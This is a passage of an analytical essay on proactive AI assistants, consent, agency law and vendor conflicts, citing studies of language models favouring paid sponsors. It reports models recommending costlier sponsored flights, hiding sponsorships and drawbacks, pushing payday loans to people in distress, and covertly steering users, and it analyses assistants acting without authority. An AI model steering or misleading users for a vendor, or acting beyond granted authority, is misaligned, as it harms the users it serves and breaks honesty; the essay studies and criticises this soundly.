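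A designer could try to handle permission inside the same calculation. Suppose Alice's annoyance if Rob acted without authority counts as −15, even when she likes the result. Rob is 99% sure that she wants a room and 97% sure that she would regard booking it as part of its job. Acting is then worth 50 × 0.99 − 40 − 15 × 0.03 = 9.05 and asking is worth 8.9, so Rob books the room. The extra term makes Rob slightly more cautious, but it still acts on a guess about its own authority, and that guess comes from the same model as its other estimates.

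An explicit limit, by contrast, rules out some actions however confident Rob is. This will sometimes stop Rob from doing something Alice would have loved, but she knows the worst that can happen without knowing how good Rob's model is. If the bank enforces a €300 limit, a badly mistaken Rob can lose her at most €300 on that card.

OpenAI offers limits of this kind. Its safety page for Dots lists "Custom Rules" and a separate check before a dot acts, and its *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that permissions determine when ChatGPT can read a connected account or act through it. A rule such as "Never spend more than €300" would not work as a limit if the system stored it in the preference model as a liking for cheap rooms, because Rob could then weigh it against a liking for quiet. A separate check helps most when it compares the planned action with what Alice wrote.

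Explicit permission can still be too broad. ChatGPT users can set defaults for their whole account before they connect a particular app, so someone might allow actions in general while thinking of a calendar, then connect a mailbox months later. Her permission would cover the mailbox even though she never considered that use. If the assistant asked again when she connected a new kind of account, she would have one more question to answer, and Voorhees's experience suggests that people don't mind a few such questions when the need for them is obvious.

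### Good assistants and the choice of ends

The strongest reason to want proactive help is that people can't ask about what they don't know. Someone who bought a television won't request a refund if they haven't noticed that the price dropped. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's chief executive of applications, argued when Pulse came out that the best human assistants help people reach their goals without waiting for a prompt, and that wealthy people have always had such assistants. A secretary, for example, is expected to remind an employer about a flight without being asked.

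But most of this value comes from noticing, and an assistant can notice things without acting on them. Even when Rob is certain that Alice wants a room, acting is worth 10 and asking is worth 9. Unless there is a deadline, acting without asking saves her at most the effort of answering. Rob can tell her about the cheaper television and leave the refund to her, as in OpenAI's example.

Very small tasks are an exception. Suppose Alice gains 0.5 when Rob files a receipt correctly, loses 0.5 when it misfiles one, and loses 1 whenever it asks her a question. Asking is then never worthwhile, and Rob should file a receipt whenever it is probably right about where the receipt goes. Many jobs are like this. Alice can also tell Rob once to file her receipts from now on. Rob then files thousands of receipts on her explicit instruction instead of unasked, and she can withdraw that instruction.

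The case against proactive assistants is that whenever they act without being asked, the model chooses the goal instead of the person. This objection is weaker when the assistant only proposes actions, since Alice makes the goal hers by agreeing to it. But proposals still influence how she spends her day. Rob finds needs in mail, calendars and bills, so it will suggest things that leave records there. Alice's intention to ring her sister may leave no record. If she works through Rob's list every morning, she will deal with the hotels and refunds but may not make the call, even though she approved every item and Rob never overruled her. Human secretaries have the same power over their employers' diaries. In both cases, the remedy is probably for the person to decide what the day is for before looking at the list.

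An assistant that acts unasked satisfies the second premise of the argument for "own goals", that the model governs action without current instruction. Whether it also follows the model against Alice's wishes depends on what it does when she turns down its suggestions. Suppose she has started staying with a friend at conferences, and Rob begins 90% sure that she wants a hotel room. If someone who no longer wants rooms is nine times as likely to dismiss a suggestion as someone who still does, her first dismissal lowers Rob's estimate to 50% and her second to 10%. After a third it is just over 1%, and Rob should stop suggesting hotels. If Rob keeps suggesting them after that, or starts booking them without asking, it is following its model of her against her wishes.

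The comparison with human assistants also leaves out how they gain so much discretion. A new secretary asks about nearly everything, and the employer hands over larger decisions after seeing how the small ones turn out. In Horvitz's calculation, Rob gains the same freedom once its own estimate passes 97.5%, whether or not Alice has seen enough of its work to agree. She could keep control over when Rob acts alone by letting it book only the kinds of trip for which she has checked, say, its last 20 proposals and would have changed none.

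## Whether a predicted choice can stand in for a person's consent

If Rob makes twenty proposals that Alice would not have changed, that is good evidence that Rob can predict her choices. But Rob still needs her permission to make the next booking alone. When Alice tells Rob to book the Garden Hotel, she *informs* Rob of what she wants and also *authorises* it to spend her money. Rob could learn what she wants just as well from a preference model that was never wrong, but it is less clear that any prediction, however accurate, could authorise Rob to act.

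### What a yes adds to a correct guess

John Rawls defended two principles of justice by arguing that rational people would choose them if they didn't know their own talents and tastes. In *The Original Position* (1973), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract "is no contract at all". A person's actual agreement is a reason to hold them to the terms, even if they misjudged their own interests. If they would have agreed but never did, that reason is missing, and the terms need some other justification.

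In one of his examples, two poker players discover in the middle of a hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw the hand in, but the other refuses because he knows he is going to win. He would certainly have accepted a rule to throw in such hands if somebody had raised it before the game, but this only helps to show that the rule is fair and sensible. He never agreed to it, so he isn't breaking an agreement by refusing.

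Hypothetical consent also goes out of date. Suppose Dworkin would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because he didn't know its value, but on Tuesday he learns that it is valuable. Nobody may force him to sell it for $100 on Wednesday. An assistant that works from a stored copy of Alice's preferences can easily act on a choice she would no longer make.

Suppose Rob, without asking, books exactly the hotel that Alice would have chosen that morning. The poker player and the owner of the painting both object to what others want to do, but Alice has no objection. Dworkin also gives an example that seems to favour Rob. A doctor finds a man unconscious and bleeding, has every reason to think he would accept a transfusion, and gives him one. The man later condemns the doctor, perhaps because of a religious conversion. Dworkin thinks the hypothetical consent still helps to justify the transfusion,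 because the man would have agreed at the time and so lost nothing when the doctor didn't consult him.

Unlike the doctor, Rob could ask. If he does, Alice can refuse for no reason, set a condition, or decide that she is tired of conferences. Even if a perfect predictor knew she would do none of these things, and she would get the same room either way, she loses the chance to make the decision herself if Rob doesn't ask. Similarly, an election official who knew for certain how everyone would vote would have no right to fill in their ballots, although the result would be the same.

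Alice's actual agreement also affects who should bear the loss if something goes wrong. If she approved the Garden and the heating fails, she at least took that risk. If Rob booked it on a prediction, she can fairly ask why she should pay, and it is a weak answer to say that she would have picked it too.

*Hypothetical Consent and Justification* (2000) sets out to defend social-contract theories that rely on hypothetical consent. Those theories try to justify political and moral principles, and nobody could realistically ask every member of a society to agree to them. An AI acting for one person can usually ask that person directly, so it has less reason to rely on hypothetical consent.

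The argument for "own goals" also doesn't apply to the perfect predictor, because the predictor never diverges from Alice's current wishes. But Rob has still spent her money without her permission.

### Deciding for patients who cannot answer

Hospitals face a version of this problem whenever a patient can't communicate and has left no instructions. Most American states then let a surrogate, usually a close relative, decide. Under the *substituted judgment* standard, the surrogate should make the decision the patient would have made. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* divides this standard into a question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that acting on the answer is right. Better predictions help answer the question but don't support the moral claim.

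Relatives often mispredict which medical treatments a patient would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) describes a 2006 review of 16 studies covering 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The patients, who could still speak for themselves, said which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations, such as a coma after a major stroke, and their surrogates independently predicted their answers. Over 151 scenarios and 19,526 pairs of answers, the surrogates were right about 68% of the time.

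Surrogates whom patients had chosen predicted the patients' wishes no more accurately than next of kin did. Discussing preferences beforehand didn't raise accuracy either, but the evidence on this is mixed. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* lists individual studies in which surrogates did better after hearing about the patient's preferences or values. Surrogates may be less accurate in real decisions than in hypothetical ones, since relatives make real decisions under stress and in grief.

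Whether 68% is good depends on how much patients' answers vary. In one scenario from *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, surrogates predicted whether patients would want a clot-dissolving drug or no treatment after a stroke. They were right about 192 of 200 patients, or 96%. But 195 of the patients wanted the drug, so a stranger who always predicted yes would have been right 97.5% of the time.

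Shalowitz and colleagues tested a rule that uses no information about the individual. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that they don't want it otherwise. In the scenarios that allowed a comparison, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates were right 78.4% of the time.

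### The personalised predictor

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, propose a system much more like Rob's model of Alice. It would be a language model fine-tuned on one person's emails, posts and medical records and, ideally, that person's answers to questions about treatment. They describe a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. The predictor would estimate what she would choose, how certain she would be, and how much she would want her family involved.

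Some critics hold that respecting a patient's autonomy means basing the decision on the patient's own reasons, not just reaching the right answer, and that a machine can't appreciate reasons. Earp and colleagues reply that nobody demands that relatives appreciate them. If a husband correctly reports what his wife recently told him she would want, doctors will accept it even if he never understood why. That is a fair reply about appreciating reasons, but the husband is passing on what his wife said about her treatment, while a model trained on her emails to friends can usually only provide a guess.

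Another objection, which Earp and colleagues credit to Mainz, is that people may care how others work out their preferences. A patient might be happy for her sister to guess her wishes but appalled if software searched her old posts to predict them. The proposed answer is to make the predictor voluntary and let people rule out particular sources in advance. This answers the objection, as accuracy alone could not, because the patient authorises the predictor herself. Earp and colleagues take no position on what to do for patients who never gave permission.

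Patients and surrogates may disagree about who should control the decision. Earp and colleagues cite research in which only 21.8% of patients still prioritized family involvement after learning that surrogates often don't know what patients want. In interviews for *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 experienced surrogates supported using predictors, but a major theme was that surrogates should determine how the decision is made. The other five wouldn't use one because they had based their decisions on the patient's best interests rather than on a predicted choice.

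The tests so far cover simpler systems than the one Earp and colleagues describe. *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. Accuracy reached 70.6%, and all three versions of the model predicted more accurately than the participants' own partners. *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues, tested GPT-4 on 50 synthetic patients based on the answers of real people with a history of cancer. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices between two treatments, the model predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy. With only five examples, its accuracy was 53%, barely above the 50% expected from guessing.

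These predictors are about as accurate as relatives, or somewhat better, but are still wrong about three times in ten. A model's fluent wording may not reflect that uncertainty. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) warns of overreach in which "algorithmic confidence is mistaken for ethical authority". A doctor given a confident prediction that a patient would refuse treatment may forget that no one has actually refused it.

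### How well models imitate named people

Researchers have tested predictions about individuals on a larger scale with *digital twins*, language models that answer questions as a particular person would. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interviewer talk with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. A language model then used the transcripts to predict their answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about attitudes and circumstances. Because people don't always give the same answers twice, the participants answered the same questions again two weeks later.

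The study first became known for its 85% figure, the twins' accuracy divided by the participants' own consistency. The researchers have since revised it, using Claude Opus 5.5 and adding survey answers to the interviews.

| Source of the prediction | Share of survey answers matched |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Everyone's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Twin given demographic facts only | 60.4% |
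| Twin given the interview | 69.4% |
| Twin given the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best of these twins scores 92% on the older measure (72.8 divided by 79.5). This is impressive, but the figure is a ratio, not the chance of correctly predicting a person's answer.

The extra information didn't help with choices about real money. In five economic games, which test traits such as generosity and trust, the best-informed twins had an average error of 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and participants differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21. Booking a hotel is not much like these games, but the result is a reason not to assume that what people say about themselves will predict how they spend.

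Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, found much weaker results. They built digital twins from people's answers to more than 500 questions, then compared the two on 164 outcomes in 19 new studies, on subjects such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation. The twins' accuracy was 0.748, compared with 0.734 for the same model with no information about the person and 0.629 for random answers. This measure gives credit for near misses, so a twin that answers 6 on a seven-point scale when the person answered 5 still scores 0.83. The correlation between people's answers and their twins' averaged only 0.20. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes another benchmark on which telling an ordinary chat model to play a particular person did not improve predictions about individuals.

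The studies differ in their models and measures, but the questions they asked probably also explain part of the gap between their results. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped with the interview, but the transcripts still contained the answer to about one question in ten and a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. Peng and colleagues chose topics less related to what the twins had been told. Rob may similarly predict Alice's choice of conference hotels well but her choice of a new phone badly.

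People's inconsistency would limit even a flawless twin. Participants changed about one answer in five within two weeks, so there may be no single hotel that Alice "would have chosen". She might pick the Garden if Rob asked on Monday and the Station if it asked two weeks later, even if nothing important had happened in between. A predictor can at best estimate the odds of each, but Alice settles which choice counts when she says yes to one.

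### Authority in agency law

The Restatement of Agency, published by an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars called the American Law Institute, summarises the American legal rules on when one person may act for another. An agent has *actual authority* when it reasonably believes that the principal wants it to act, and that belief accords with what she has communicated to it. The Restatement calls this communication a *manifestation*, which can consist of conduct as well as words.

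Actual authority is *express* when Alice states it, as in "book the Garden for Tuesday". It is *implied* when the agent can reasonably infer it from her words or conduct. For example, if she asks a human travel agent for a room, the agent may give the hotel her name without checking first. It is also relevant whether the principal knew of similar earlier actions and went along with them, according to a Restatement comment quoted in *Ratification* by Deborah DeMott, who was the Restatement's reporter.

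*Apparent authority* depends on what a third party reasonably believes about an agent's authority. If Alice tells a hotel that her travel agent handles her bookings, and later privately forbids the agent to book there, the hotel may still be able to hold her to a booking the agent makes. Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2025) explains that actual authority depends instead on the agent's own belief, but that both beliefs must be traceable to the principal, who is Alice in this example.

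By this standard, an accurate prediction isn't enough for consent. Suppose Rob infers from Alice's messages to her sister that she would love a week in Lisbon. The messages may be excellent evidence of what she wants, but she wasn't communicating anything to Rob. If she has seen and paid for 20 conference bookings that Rob made unasked, her conduct towards him supports a similar booking next time, but not a holiday in Lisbon.

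A prediction that a person would refuse can end an agent's authority, even though a prediction that she would agree can't create it. According to the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), actual authority ends when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer assent, even if she hasn't said so. This would be a good rule for Rob, which could hold back based on its preference model alone but would need some indication of consent from Alice before acting. The rule also bears on the fourth premise of the argument for "own goals", because a human agent who kept following old notes despite good evidence that the principal now wanted something else would usually have lost the authority to act for her.

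These rules apply to Rob only by analogy. Kleinberger (2011) states in a textbook on agency law that a computer program cannot be an agent, even when it serves as an intermediary. A court would probably treat Rob as a tool used by either Alice or the company that runs it, and would then have to decide which was responsible for the booking.

### Accepting or rejecting the act afterwards

A principal can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards. This is called *ratification*, and it binds her as if the agent had been authorised all along. DeMott explains that the principal has to know all the material facts and that her approval has to refer to the particular act.

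In one case, a lawyer settled an injured client's claim for $25,000 without the client's permission and stole the money. A fund that protects clients from dishonest lawyers paid the client the same amount, and the other driver's insurer argued that the client had ratified the settlement by keeping this payment. The court held that keeping the payment did not clearly ratify the settlement, because nothing the client had signed indicated that taking it would approve what the lawyer had done.

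Silence alone is usually weak evidence of assent, but it can count as assent if the principal's past dealings give the other party reason to interpret it that way. Keeping the benefit of the act can also count as assent. If Alice reads the booking, knows the price and terms, and sleeps in the room, it would be hard for her to deny that she accepted it, but she has not accepted it if she never noticed the charge.

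Even when Alice clearly accepts a booking, she may not be pleased with it. DeMott points out that a principal may ratify only to avoid a greater loss. Alice might keep an unwanted room because cancelling would cost nearly as much, and Rob would then be wrong to record that she likes the hotel.

Letting people decide afterwards can also be unfair to the other party. Suppose Rob books a €200 room without authority. If the price falls to €150 before Alice looks, she can reject the booking and get a cheaper room, and if it rises to €250, she can ratify the booking. DeMott compares this right to ratify or reject to an option, which is valuable even if the holder never uses it. Here the hotel gives Alice the option for free, whereas a refundable rate is fairer because she pays for it. If that rate is €15 higher than the ordinary one, she pays €15 so that Rob can book before asking her.

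### When a prediction is enough

A prediction can justify acting when a person can't answer and waiting would harm them, as with the bleeding man. Alice's being in a meeting is not enough to meet these conditions. Even when they are met, the authority to act seldom comes from the prediction. The law gives a surrogate the power to decide, and a predictor only advises the surrogate.

A prediction is also enough when the person has given permission in advance. If Alice says, "Book any conference hotel under €250 that you think I'd like," her words authorise the booking, and the assistant uses the model only to choose the hotel. Agency law allows a principal to authorise everything an agent does on their behalf, but giving a new assistant such broad permission would be rash. A person's wishes can also change after they give permission. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review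 in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences about end-of-life care in unpredictable ways. The assistant should therefore ask Alice to renew her permission now and then.

Acting on a prediction does little harm if Alice will see what Rob has done and can undo it easily, without loss to anyone else. How much harm it does depends on how often Rob is wrong and how often she notices. Suppose Rob makes 50 refundable room bookings a year and she catches three-quarters of the mistakes in time. She ends up with one unwanted room a year if 8% of the bookings are wrong, and about four if 30% are wrong, which is roughly the error rate of the medical predictors.

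Some decisions meet none of these conditions, however accurate the prediction. Suppose a company offers Alice a job and Rob is certain she will take it. She can answer for herself, she has never told Rob to accept jobs for her, and withdrawing an acceptance would embarrass her and inconvenience the company. Rob can draft the reply and leave it for her to send.

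## Conflicts between the vendor's interests and the user's preferences

Suppose Alice has told Rob to book any conference hotel under €250 that it thinks she would like. The room that would suit her best costs €180, but Rob books one at €240 because that hotel pays a commission to the *vendor*, the company that builds or operates the assistant and may profit from what it recommends. Alice permitted the spending, and Rob's notes about her may be perfectly accurate. An assistant might serve the user's ends or, if the argument for "own goals" succeeds, its own. The commission adds a third possibility, that Rob serves the vendor's ends even if it knows exactly what Alice wants.

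### A weighted sum of two interests

A simple model of the conflict gives each option a score:

score = (1 − *w*) × value to the user + *w* × profit to the vendor

The weight *w* runs from 0, where only the user's preferences count, to 1, where only the vendor's interests do. Suppose Alice values a cheap flight at 100 and a sponsored one at 60, and the vendor earns 50 on the sponsored flight and nothing on the cheap one. The cheap flight scores 100(1 − *w*), and the sponsored one scores 60(1 − *w*) + 50*w*. The system recommends the sponsored flight when *w* exceeds 4/9, or about 0.44.

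In general, if the sponsored option is worth *d* less to the user and earns the vendor *m* more, it wins once *w* is above *d*/(*d* + *m*). If Alice would lose 40, the sponsored option wins only with a heavy weight on the vendor's profit, but if she would lose 2, a weight of less than 0.04 is enough. A slight bias therefore lets the vendor win nearly all the close calls. With *w* at 0.1, Rob switches to the sponsored option whenever Alice loses less than about 5.6. If this happens on 25 bookings a year and she loses 5 on each, she is 125 worse off. That is more than the cheap flight was worth to her, but she would be unlikely to complain about any single booking.

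A good preference model makes this kind of steering harder to notice. Suppose Alice complains only when a recommendation is at least 10 points worse than the best option. If Rob's estimates of her losses can be wrong by 8 points in either direction, Rob can substitute a sponsored hotel without risking a complaint only when the estimated loss is below 2. If the estimates are wrong by at most 1 point, Rob can do so whenever the estimated loss is below 9. An accurate model also tells Rob which true facts will appeal to her. If the sponsored hotel is quiet, Rob can mention that first and the taxi ride last. And because most of Rob's suggestions suit her, she has little reason to suspect the rest. A crude model can also hide steering, because a bad suggestion looks like an honest mistake, but Alice would trust the model less to begin with.

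Most remedies for a faulty preference model are useless here, because Alice's profile was never wrong. She can read it, correct it and answer every question Rob asks, and the booking will not change. The third premise of the argument for "own goals", that the model diverges from her current wishes, may be false. She needs to know whether Rob's behaviour depends on the commission. If the commission moved from the Station Hotel to the Garden, and Rob's recommendation moved with it while her wishes stayed the same, then the vendor's earnings would be determining what Rob pursues. Rob would resemble the executor who goes to court over a will, faithfully serving the goal of someone other than the people in front of him.

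### Asking models to favour a sponsor

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested how readily language models favour a vendor's interests. They used 23 models from seven families, mostly as assistants on a flight-booking site. In the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions, the researchers named airlines that paid the operator a commission and suggested that the model prioritise their flights, leaving it free to recommend others. They picked the sponsors at random for each trial so that a model's preference for a particular airline would not skew the results. They ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

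The tests covered seven situations in which the company's interest departs from the user's.

| Situation | What would favour the company | What the models did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing between two flights | Recommending the sponsored one at about twice the price | 18 of 23 models did so more than half the time |
| The user asks to book another airline | Bringing up a sponsored alternative | Every model did so at least sometimes, Grok 4.1 Fast always |
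| Describing both flights | Lying or flattering the sponsored one | No false facts; Grok 4.1 Fast flattered it over 90% of the time, Claude 4.5 Opus almost never |
| Mentioning the sponsorship | Leaving it out | Left out 65% of the time on average |
| The sponsored flight has a drawback, its price | Leaving the price out | Left out 21% of the time on average |
| A maths problem the model can solve | Promoting a paid study service | From 0% (GPT-5.1) to 47% (Grok 4.1 Fast); all the models also tried to solve the problem |
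| Someone in financial trouble asks for advice | Recommending a payday lender | 0–1% for Claude 4.5 Opus, at least 60% for the other nine models tested |

In the first situation, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight 83% of the time, Qwen 3 Next 70%, GPT-5.1 50%, Gemini 3 Pro 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus 28%. Although Claude 4.5 Opus had the lowest rate of the five, it failed to disclose the sponsorship at least 95% of the time when it brought up a sponsored alternative.

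The models also recommended the sponsored flight more often to users whose details, such as occupation, suggested a high income. On average, they recommended it to 64.1% of well-off users and 48.6% of poorer ones. The gap was widest for DeepSeek-R1, at 62 percentage points, and was 2 points for Claude 4.5 Opus. Letting the models reason before answering raised the rate for well-off users by 17.5 points and lowered it for poorer users by about 9, though that fall could be due to chance. The sponsored flight cost $700 more and was no better, so rich customers who chose it lost money for nothing, although the gap is partly excusable because the extra $700 matters less to them. In a further test in which the user could not afford either flight, the models still recommended the sponsored one 31.5% of the time on average.

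Wu and colleagues also fitted a version of the weighted sum to the models' choices, with one coefficient for the user's interest, one for the commission, and a constant for the model's general readiness to recommend a sponsor. The constant was high for most models. Their choices generally responded to the flight's effect on the user's finances, but much less consistently to the size of the commission. So these models behaved more as if the prompt's request for sponsored flights added a fixed bonus to each one than as if they were weighing Alice's money against the company's.

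The operator asked for the bias in these tests, so the results are not evidence of a secret agenda. A model that recommended the cheap flight was declining a request from the company that deployed it. The tests measure how much protection users have when an operator makes such a request, and most of the models provided little. Newer models have since replaced the ones in the study and may behave better or worse. Still, models of the same generation differed, which shows that the bias isn't an unavoidable result of following instructions.

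### What a short request from the user can change

*Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa et al., 2026) repeated the experiments with ten open-weight models and two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. On average, the open-weight models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time and the OpenAI models 53%. The size of the commission again made little difference. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the commission from 1% to 20% of the fare changed the rate by at most 7 percentage points, while raising the user's wealth from $500 to $200,000 changed it by about 80.

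Three language models judged the same replies from the ten open models. The measured rate of sponsored recommendations ranged from 47% to 71%, depending on which one judged them, but all three gave closely matching figures for the effect of adding a sentence or so to the user's message.

| Addition to the user's message | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
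| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The user had more influence than the company did. When the researchers told GPT-4o in its system prompt to serve only the customer, its rate fell from 45% to 26%, while the user's request for a table brought it to zero. In the earlier study, the same kind of instruction from the operator backfired with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, whose rates of recommending the sponsored flight often exceeded 90% afterward.

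The successful requests all tell the model to choose by price, which leaves little for a sponsor or a preference model to decide, so the table itself may not explain their success. Choosing by price works for two similar flights, but if Alice chose hotels that way, she would end up in a cheap room above a bar. She could ask for a table with columns for noise and distance and then choose for herself, but this is Drexler's menu of options, and it takes up the attention she wanted Rob to save. She also has to know that the request is worth making. With a proactive assistant, there may be no message in which to make the request, although a standing instruction could serve the same purpose.

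Neither study found a comparable protection against harmful products. In the replication, each of the two OpenAI models promoted a payday lender to a person in financial distress in all 100 of its trials, and the ten open models did so in 958 of 1,000. Maier and colleagues did not try their requests in this situation. They argue that such a person is in no position to shop around, and that only safety training by the developer would help. They seem right about the person, but a request to list the total cost of each way of borrowing might still have changed the models' advice, and would have been easy to test.

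### Whether people notice

People cannot discount steering they do not recognise, and in one experiment most participants noticed no promotion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people choose an e-book to receive, using either an ordinary search engine or a chatbot built on one of five leading models. The researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. People who used the search engine chose a sponsored book 22.4% of the time, close to the 20% expected by chance, while those who used the chatbot did so 61.2% of the time. When the researchers told the model to conceal its intent, fewer than 10% of people detected it. An explicit "Sponsored" label did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence.

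Choosing a book to receive as part of a study is a low-stakes decision, and people may defer to a chatbot more readily there than when they spend their own money on a flight. The experiment also provides little evidence about the value of an accurate profile. *Ads That Talk Back*, by Tang, Sun and colleagues, comes closer to testing this. Its chatbot built a profile of each user from the conversation, such as a man in his thirties interested in travel, and worked a suitable product into its answers. Among the 179 participants, those who used the GPT-4o version found it more helpful with the advertising than without. The weaker GPT-3.5 promoted products more clumsily, and one participant remarked that it "was more of a salesperson". In the groups with a disclosure, only 51.7% of people noticed it, and just two clicked on it.

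The study did not compare good profiles with bad ones, so the difference between the two chatbots could come entirely from how well they write. Still, the result fits the prediction that steering is hardest to notice when the assistant performs well.

### Measuring a vendor's influence from outside

Alice sees one recommendation at a time, so she can't tell what Rob would have suggested if nobody had paid. An auditor can make that comparison, and *TourMart* (Liu, 2026) proposes a method for doing so with travel assistants. The auditor presents the same package of flights and hotel to the same traveller twice, once with a message from a language model that has been told about the commission and once with a factual template that contains no sales language. Only the message changes, so any difference in how often travellers accept must come from it.

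In a trial with 143 pairs, the commission-aware message raised acceptance by 7.69 percentage points when one model played the travellers. With another model, the rise was 3.5 points and became statistically clear only with a larger sample. Liu chose offers that the travellers were close to accepting or refusing, so the effect would be smaller across ordinary bookings. The travellers were language models whose impressions fed into a fixed decision rule, and nobody has yet checked whether real people respond the same way. The comparison also counts any persuasive effect of lively writing as steering, even if the commission had nothing to do with it.

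A more direct test for Alice would vary which hotel pays. An auditor could give Rob the same request and profile many times, switch the sponsor at random, and count how often Rob recommends the sponsoring hotel. Wu's team randomised sponsors this way in the laboratory. Only the vendor can switch the commissions in a live product, so an outside auditor would need the vendor's cooperation or a legal right to demand it.

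A vendor's interests can also show up in a model's answers when no sponsor is involved. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) asked 21 models from seven AI companies to discuss 206 unflattering news stories about those companies, and used other models to score how favourable each reply was. It then tested whether a company's models were more favourable to their maker than to other companies, after adjusting for how other models treated the same stories. On a scale where 0 means no loyalty and 1 means complete loyalty, xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. The study found no evidence of the bias in models from Google, Meta or Alibaba.

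The effects are small, and for all four vendors the newest model tested was the least biased. Nobody could detect a bias of this size in a single conversation, though. Its cause is unknown. A vendor might have trained for it, or it might be a side effect of something else, such as training data written by employees. Finke and Casper also consider that a model might have developed on its own the goal of protecting its vendor. Such a goal would serve the vendor even though the vendor never chose it.

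### Advertising in ChatGPT and rival products

OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October, they were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Adults on the Free plan and the low-cost Go plan see the ads in a labelled box below the answer. OpenAI is also testing a format that appears while ChatGPT generates an image.

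OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* states that ads do not influence answers, that they run on separate systems from the chat model, and that advertisers cannot shape or rank ChatGPT's answers. By default, ChatGPT does not have access to the ad shown below its reply. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) explains that a different language model selects candidate ads based on the conversation. Relevance and advertisers' bids then help determine which ad appears.

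In terms of the weighted sum, OpenAI promises that *w* is zero in the answer and makes its money from advertisements in a separate box. This is a much better arrangement than the one in the flight experiments, where the same model had to please both sides. In *Ads for Agents*, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026) say they know of only one outside audit of advertisements in a working chatbot, which confirmed that ChatGPT keeps them separate from the text. But this separation doesn't show that the answers are independent of the advertisers. Testing that would require comparing answers with and without the advertiser.

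Advertisements that are kept separate from the answers can still draw on the preference model. If a user has personalised advertising and memory switched on, ChatGPT may use past chats and saved memories to select an advertisement. A note that Alice likes quiet hotels could help Rob answer her and help a hotel advertise to her. OpenAI says that advertisers never see the chats or memories and receive only totals such as views and clicks. Users can switch personalisation off, though the current conversation still affects which advertisements they see, and they can delete the data held for advertising. OpenAI does not place advertisements near conversations about health or politics, and clicking on an advertisement adds nothing to a user's memory. OpenAI did not initially offer personalised advertisements in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

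In September 2026, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of "Sponsored Agents", which people can talk to after clicking an advertisement. A sponsored agent works for the business, as a salesperson does, and this is fine as long as the user remembers that they are no longer talking to their own assistant.

Other vendors have made different choices. Qiu and Mei (2026) compiled these from the companies' own documents in May 2026, in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*.

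| Product | Stated position |
|---|---|
| Google AI Overviews | Advertisements above and below the answer, and within it in some markets |
| Microsoft Copilot | Advertisements below the answer, with a line explaining their connection to the conversation |
| Meta AI | Conversations may be used to personalise advertising across Meta's platforms; no paid placement in chats disclosed |
| Perplexity | Product listings with direct purchase, but advertisers cannot pay to appear in them |
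| Claude | No advertisements, and no influence from advertisers on answers |

A company can revise any of these policies, and they mostly concern visible products and brands. Qiu and Mei distinguish three deeper kinds of commercial influence: framing a subject favourably, directing people towards a particular action, and changing what they want over time. People can't discount influence they don't notice, and when no product appears, there is nothing to label. Labelling is also difficult when an assistant acts for the user. Dots and Muse can complete a purchase, and a finished booking has no place for a separate, labelled advertisement. A vendor that wanted to earn money from the choice of hotel would have to influence which hotel the assistant books.

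### What advertising pays for

The argument for accepting some of this is that advertising gives people a service they would otherwise have to pay for or do without. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reported in August that advertising revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion, and said the free tier it supports helps keep ChatGPT available to more than a billion weekly users. That is less than a dollar a year per user, which probably covers only a small part of the cost of serving them.

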